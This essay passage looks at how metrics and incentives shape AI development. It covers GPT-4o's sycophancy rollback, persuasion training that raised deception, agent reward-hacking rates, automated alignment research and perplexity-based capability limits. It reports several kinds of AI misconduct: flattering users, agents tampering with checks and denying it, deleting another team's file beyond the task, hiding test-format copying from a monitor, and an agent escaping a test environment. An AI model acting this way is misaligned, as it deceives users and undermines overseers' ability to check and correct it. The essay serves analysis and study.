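That second error seems to have contributed to a failure at OpenAI in April 2025. After an update, GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

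A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came about. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

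Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Similarly, in Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employee with two tasks shifts effort toward one when the employer adds a bonus for it.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those on the model's behaviour, and in an A/B test with a small group of users. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not mention sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured it. Managers gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' vague concerns, and launched the update.

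The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to test for sycophancy before every launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might invite volunteers to try new versions early.

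OpenAI made the correction within days, far faster than any regulatory remedy for pollution, car ratings or social media. It could restore an old model without anyone's permission, and the flattery was obvious in ordinary conversations. A harm that built up over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, would be harder to notice within days. The company acknowledged part of this problem in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

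### Whether users prefer flattery

The A/B test is also experimental evidence about what users want. People who tried the more sycophantic model seemed to like it, and OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If that is generally true, competition for users will not reliably remove sycophancy, and developers that train on user approval will tend to produce more of it.

The test is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The update changed several things at once, so users may have liked its fresher knowledge or better memory and tolerated the flattery. OpenAI gave no figures for the size of the preference. The same model then went out to the wider public, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to act, partly because of user feedback. People may enjoy a flattering answer at first but tire of flattery when it is repeated, much as Twitter users engaged with angry political posts that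 they said they did not want.

A better experiment would vary only the flattery in each answer and ask people again after weeks of use. It would also need a measure of whether the advice had helped them that is independent of their satisfaction, since sycophantic models are good at satisfying users.

### Training models to win customers and voters

OpenAI made its model flatter people unintentionally, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when someone deliberately trains a model to win people over. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

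Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two versions of each message and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the writing model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the writing model to stay truthful throughout. Another language model then checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article.

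The next table gives the second method's results. A 50% win rate would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
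| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In five of the six rows, the model became more persuasive and less truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language also became more common in campaign statements, and more social media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour.

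The increases sound more dramatic as percentages because the starting numbers were small. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from about 17 to 49 posts in a set of 1,024. This result barely changed when El and Zou repeated the check three times.

The sales result for Llama is much weaker. One of the three checks flagged 1.8% of the untrained model's pitches and 2.7% of the trained model's, while the other two each flagged 2.5% for both models. The study's headline also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised deception by only 5.7%.

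Llama's social media posts became more truthful with training, so winning an audience does not always require deception. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' life stories with simple demographic profiles, training still made the models more persuasive and still increased misleading sales pitches and populism. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

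Simulated audiences know only what the message tells them, whereas a real customer can read reviews, return a product that isn't silicone and avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabrication and so reduce the problem. They tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the descriptions also persuaded people, but it does not show that the false claims caused the preference or that buyers would have stayed satisfied.

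The experiment therefore supports the incentive claim well and the divergence claim in part. It also shows one existing check. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of the company's models on election messages, though OpenAI had no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

### How often AI agents cheat

Developers now train many models as agents that complete tasks, such as fixing software until it passes automatic checks. An agent can raise its score by doing the work or by tampering with the checks, and researchers call the second approach reward hacking.

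AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

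These figures suggest that training on a score does not inevitably produce a model that cheats. The leading developers all use such training, and some of their models rarely cheat. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates differ widely even within one company. But Gray Swan did not vary the training, so its comparison cannot show which differences between the models explain their cheating rates.

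An earlier British test found a narrower range of rule-breaking rates. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had to solve cybersecurity problems within set rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules at least once and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute thinks the behaviour depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. The two tests used different tasks, so the lower rates in December do not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved.

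Tests also count only the cheating that evaluators can recognise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often in its written reasoning. It does not show that the model took fewer shortcuts. Cheating may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

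### Automated repair of measurable failures

Researchers can also optimise for fewer alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that did this for ten problems, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and breaches of privacy. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour and received a score.

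The score was a proxy, so Chen and colleagues made it hard to game. For each problem, they used three to five different tests, calculated the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed on each, and took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one of two tests and 20% on the other scores 40%, and a method that closes all of one gap and none of the other scores zero. As in the square-root version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, success at one task cannot make up for neglecting another. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate AI monitor read their code before each run.

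The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also improved results on a test that the agents did not know about, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every problem. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them.

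Much depended on the design of the score. When the agents optimised a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The models also became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for lost abilities used samples too small to rule out drops of that size, so the methods passed it.

The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten cases they copied the format of the tests into their training data and tried to hide this from the monitor. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

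### Values that are hard to measure

Chen and colleagues chose problems for which good tests already existed, and they describe those tests as only proxies for how models behave in real use. They did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They also expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make experiments on those failures slow. Progress in fixing them could then fall behind progress in abilities that developers can test in minutes.

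*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI agent is deliberately sabotaging the work, because many studies may share one mistake. Suppose each of ten safety tests has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, it can be as high as one in ten. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, and people may not notice a shared mistake in work they can't judge reliably.

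Sycophancy is a more hopeful precedent. OpenAI had no launch test for it in April 2025, and sixteen months later it was one of the ten problems that automated researchers could reduce. A value that is hard to measure can become easier to measure once people know what to look for. For sycophancy, however, that took a public failure, and the tests check fairly simple things, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

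It is much harder to test whether a chatbot's advice improves someone's life over several years. A developer could ask users a month later whether they were glad they took the advice, which would be a better measure than a thumbs-up after ten seconds. But a model trained on those later answers could also learn to give harmful advice that users don't regret because they never discover the harm.

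## What AI companies are paid for and who checks them

Even if a developer could measure whether its chatbot's advice had helped people a month later, it would still need a reason to train on that measure. Its revenue may provide that reason, depending on how it charges.

### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertisements

OpenAI earns money in all three ways. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of advertisements for American adults who use the free version or ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive Plus and Pro subscriptions and the business plans have no advertisements. Labelled advertisements appear below an answer when a sponsor's product is relevant to the conversation. The test began on 9 February, and OpenAI opened a self-service system for advertisers on 5 May, according to Coinlive's *OpenAI launches advertising platform*.

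Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot free of advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that advertisements would conflict with the aim of acting unambiguously in users' interests. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because businesses supply about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue.

The next table compares a company's incentives when it serves one user. Suppose she does 50 tasks a month with a chatbot and needs four messages for each, until an improved model cuts that to two. Each message costs the company 2 cents to answer. The amounts show what the company has left each month after paying for the answers. The prices are invented.

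| How the company charges | Before (200 messages) | After (100 messages) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20 a month | $16 | $18 | +$2 |
| Fee of 5 cents a message | $6 | $3 | −$3 |
| Advertising worth 3 cents a message | $2 | $1 | −$1 |

The user is better off in every row, but the company gains only under the subscription. A company that charges by the message may still make the improvement if a rival is about to offer it, because earning $3 is better than losing the customer. Each task would also cost the user 10 cents instead of 20, so she may bring more of them. At 100 tasks a month, the company would earn $6 again.

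With a subscription, the company also earns the extra $2 if its answers get worse and she gives up on half her tasks, at least until she cancels. Subscriptions therefore reward useful answers mainly through renewals. Users of a free service have no subscription to renew, so their dissatisfaction affects revenue only if they use it less.

OpenAI says that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. Search Engine Land reports a similar ranking that puts trust above value to users, value to advertisers and revenue. But more messages leave more room for advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, people on the free version can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer free messages a day.

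The promise also covers only one metric. Facebook expected its 2018 ranking change to reduce time spent, but then protected the number of comments and reshares instead. OpenAI could keep its promise and still train on users' thumbs-up ratings, which contributed to the flattering model it withdrew in 2025. It could also favour updates that make people return more often.

Advertising could also affect what a chatbot talks about. A conversation about a new kitchen is worth more to advertisers than one about grief, so a company could earn more by steering people toward purchases without making conversations any longer. OpenAI says ads do not influence answers, and it keeps them away from health, mental health and politics. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. There is no evidence that OpenAI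 trains its models this way, but outsiders cannot check because the company does not publish everything it rewards in training.

### Selective testing for a public ranking

Chatbot Arena became the best-known public ranking of AI models because it used real people's questions. Anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula developers use to train reward models.

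*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The organisers also did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could use.

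Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The study's simulations also show a gain, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

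Real versions differ, so some of the advantage from choosing among them is genuine. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model of selection, the winner is probably both better and luckier than the rest.

Training on the site's data gives clearer evidence that a model can rise in the ranking without getting much better in general. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third between them.

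Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes with the companies they criticised, though they disclosed this and described their tests in detail. Their findings support the incentive claim, since companies put effort into a score that earned them nothing directly. The researchers did not measure whether customers ended up with worse chatbots. They proposed simple remedies, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three private versions per company. The organisers could adopt both without anyone's permission, but they depended on the large developers for the models that made the ranking worth reading.

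### Counting code and tokens

Companies that buy AI tools also set themselves targets. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order.

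Developers can easily game this metric by splitting one change into three, but the evidence suggests that few did. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Output also rose by only about 10% when the order came into force. Most of the increase came later, as individual developers started using AI and then used it more, so the tools may have mattered more than the target. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

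The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of pull requests tripled across the company while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's case of an employee who neglects the task that earns no bonus. It is harmful only if the automated reviewers miss problems that people would have caught. Reversed code changes reveal defects that someone notices quickly, but not code that becomes expensive to maintain after three years.

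Some employers reward the use of AI itself. He and colleagues mention that Shopify expects every employee to use it effectively, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt it. Token use per employee is a convenient measure for such a policy, but it measures a cost. At the company they studied, monthly spending on tokens for one AI tool rose roughly 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose to only about 1.7 times their earlier level, so token spending per pull request increased more than tenfold.

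These developers would have looked 20 times as productive if judged by token use. A token target would also be easier to game than a pull-request target, since an employee could ask an AI agent to redo finished work all night and the AI supplier would still collect its fee. But this company set no token target, so its figures show how misleading the measure can be, not how much waste such targets cause.

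Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to follow AI's effects further, from writing code to people using the finished software. They measured coding activity in commits, the changes that programmers save to a project. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised this activity by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

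The developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. More new apps appeared, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. The gap is even wider for lines of code. Agents that edit code alongside a programmer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, according to IT Brew.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build and checking it. They estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a standard formula with that elasticity, if both contributions start at 1 and count equally,

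output = ((*A*^−3 + *H*^−3) / 2)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the contribution of AI and *H* that of people. Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 increases output by only 24%, and no amount of extra AI could increase it by more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

An employer or investor who counted commits could badly misjudge the benefits of AI, although none of this shows that programmers gamed anything. Downloads are also a flawed metric. New apps need time to find users, people have limited time for apps, and a program someone writes for her own use may be valuable without appearing in a store.

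### Lawsuits and laws on companion chatbots

Outside pressure on chatbot makers has come mainly through American courts and state laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe conversations in which the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

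If the states win, courts can impose penalties and order the company to change its conduct. A settlement can do the same without a trial. These cases could therefore do more than the Los Angeles social media verdict, which only awarded damages. The states can also more easily attribute the harmful words to the company, because a chatbot's maker cannot say that another user wrote them. They still have to prove that the product contributed to the harm, and nobody can tell from a few terrible conversations among hundreds of millions of users how common they are.

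No court has ruled on the states' claims, so any effect so far comes from the threat of liability. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued it. The timing suggests that the suit mattered, although the company might have acted only because of the heavy press coverage the case brought.

New York and California require operators of companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs, to take precautions before anyone has suffered harm. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both require a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. New York operators must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California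 operators must remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break, and injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Neither law stops a company from training a chatbot to keep people talking. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that part. Break reminders may do little, as the European Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok suggest.

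Evidence of the California law's effect will take time, because operators are not required to begin annual reports to the state until July 2027. The reports must include how often operators referred users to crisis services, but this number will be hard to interpret. A low count could mean that few users were in distress, or that the chatbot failed to recognise those who were.

### Anthropic's trust and outside evaluators

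A company can also change who controls it. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes how control is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly own the company's shares, so they do not profit personally when the price rises. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

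Public shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to put advertisements in Claude, even if they all vote for it. The directors the trust elects could replace the chief executive or reject a plan. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal reason to maximise the share price. The founders can give these shares away without losing their controlling vote.

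This structure protects the founders' decisions from investors, whatever those decisions are. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta's shareholder votes, yet he reportedly would not accept changes to Facebook's feed that materially reduced its engagement metric. Anthropic's trust is a check that Meta lacks, but its powers can be amended. A company that needs to raise billions of dollars must also still please investors, who can refuse to buy its shares.

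The trust's effect is hard to observe, because managers may drop plans they expect the directors to reject. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). No public evidence links that decision to the trust.

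Outside evaluators can examine evidence that the public never sees, but only on terms the company accepts. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, which is more than factories in Gujarat allowed their auditors. It could not make Anthropic act on the findings.

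In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the share of AI research that AI performs. The value of this will depend on whether they can publish findings that embarrass the company.

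### Perplexity as a speed limit

The metrics so far reward companies for higher numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a metric for holding companies back. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no company would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

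Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage it has not seen before, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*),

where *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that number.

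Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The log-perplexity is 0.66 and the perplexity is 1.93, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and 1 is perfect, so a limit would forbid models from scoring below a set value. Pachocki expects major new abilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which on this scale is a perplexity of about 2.

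Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Pachocki argues that pretraining is the main source of new abilities. If he is right, perplexity could serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. It is also a single number that companies already calculate.

OpenAI published results for 13 of its models, measured on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement may have produced part of the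 change.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. The company's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI wants these limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one.

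Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss misses the progress that comes after pretraining, that companies can manipulate it, and that using it as a limit could push them toward riskier training.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan illustrated the first objection with OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 had much more reinforcement learning and scored 142.5 on an overall measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

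OpenAI's graph supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that when perplexity stayed the same, models with downloadable weights improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It may not hold, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

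Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to make its loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be highly capable, but it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Car makers had a similar incentive in 2018, when declaring higher emissions would have given them easier targets later.

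Even honest companies would get different numbers, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. If another developer split the four-token passage above into six tokens and its model gave it the same probability, the log-perplexity would be 0.44 instead of 0.66. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. The straightforward solution is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens and test everyone on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could easily prepare such a test.

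The third objection is the most serious for safety. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies have a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains with thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. This is the two-task problem again, except that the limit discourages the measured activity and so pushes effort into the unmeasured one.

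Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear than loss is, but companies could game them too. Unlike loss, they depend on how hard the tester tries. Under a limit, a developer would benefit if its model did badly on the tests, so it might not try very hard to find out what the model could do.

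The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki listed the neglect of later training as a weakness and proposed using other measurements too. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but still favour a limit on perplexity, because companies could amend a flawed standard once they had one. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to relax it, models could improve very suddenly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on those methods, though that limit would be harder to check than a perplexity score.

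OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Those details matter at least as much as the choice of metric, since every developer would gain from being the only one to cross the line. In September an AI agent escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments. The company says it responded by pausing work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". A company may accept that disadvantage for a few weeks after a frightening incident, but under a lasting limit it would have to keep accepting it while its rivals decided whether to do the same.

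## Arguments for and against expecting the same pattern in AI

Companies have sold AI chatbots to the public for only a few years, so forecasts of how well the industry will serve people over decades rely heavily on analogy with older industries. The analogy could fail at any step. AI companies might respond to their metrics as strongly as car makers did but do little damage, or they might cause damage but repair it much faster than car makers did.

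### How a wish for connection becomes revenue

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a social media user's wishes are lost as information about them passes up through a company. The user wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation system records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because people at each level see only the figure that reaches them from below.

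Small losses compound along such a chain. Suppose each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and the errors are independent and follow bell curves. Then the correlation between connection and revenue is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Higher revenue still goes with more connection on average, but about three-quarters of the variation in revenue is unrelated to connection.

A metric can also narrow what people ask for. When politicians judge schools by test scores, parents and voters start comparing scores too. Edelman and colleagues argue that the debate then focuses on how to raise the scores, and nobody voices the shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens.

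A free chatbot has a similar chain. Its user wants good advice, the developer trains on thumbs-up ratings, managers count weekly users and investors watch revenue. The flattering version of GPT-4o suggests that users can give a thumbs-up to advice that isn't good. A coding tool has a shorter chain, since a customer who pays by the token can run the code it writes and stop paying if the code doesn't work. The analogy with social media is therefore closer for a companion chatbot than for much of what AI developers sell to businesses.

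### Getting better at what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more broadly that machine learning, which lets people try vastly more options, would help them much more with persuading others than with informing them. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep whatever works. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because the campaigner has no quick way to check whether that help succeeded.

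Christiano expects institutions to drift in the same direction. A police force that aims to reduce complaints might begin by preventing crime and end by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. He thinks people would cope "for a while" by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses, much as Europe did with its car tests. But eventually the system would become too complex for people to correct by their own reasoning. They would have to automate the corrections, and the automated correctors would also optimise something measurable.

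The history of energy and social media provides no test of that last step. Europe was slow to reform its fuel ratings, but engineers understood the cheating and knew how to prevent it.

History is more reassuring about the earlier steps, because people usually abandon a method that gives absurd results. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to calculate an ideal diet for himself. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he ruled out vinegar, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more attempts he gave up and relied on common sense. But Dantzig could see at once that the results were absurd, and he would have had to follow the diet himself, whereas a voter who has come to believe a persuasive falsehood gets no such warning.

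Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the slow decline Christiano described could last. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Shulman argued that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would soon use it to build better-behaved AI and to undo mistakes such as click-maximising feeds. He thought that without such AI, they would lose control almost completely. Christiano had already said in the same exchange that, in his median expectation, people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

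Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, which is some evidence for Shulman's hopeful scenario. But all ten problems already had good tests, so this success doesn't resolve Christiano's worry about goals that nobody can measure.

### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because governments and companies depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education partly because they needed skilled workers, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work, the same could become true of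 every government.

Workers receive about 60% of America's national output. Suppose output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the workers' share falls to 10%. Their income rises by two-thirds, from 60 to 100, while everyone else's rises from 40 to 900. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but the economy responds to them less and less. In their more extreme case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. Falling wages might be a late warning, since in their simplified model wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

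This goes further than anything that has happened in energy or social media. Utilities still need paying customers, and TikTok still needs viewers. The closest precedent is the treatment of people who live downwind of a factory, whose consent the owner never needed.

The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the damage depends on the institutions a country has before the new revenue arrives.

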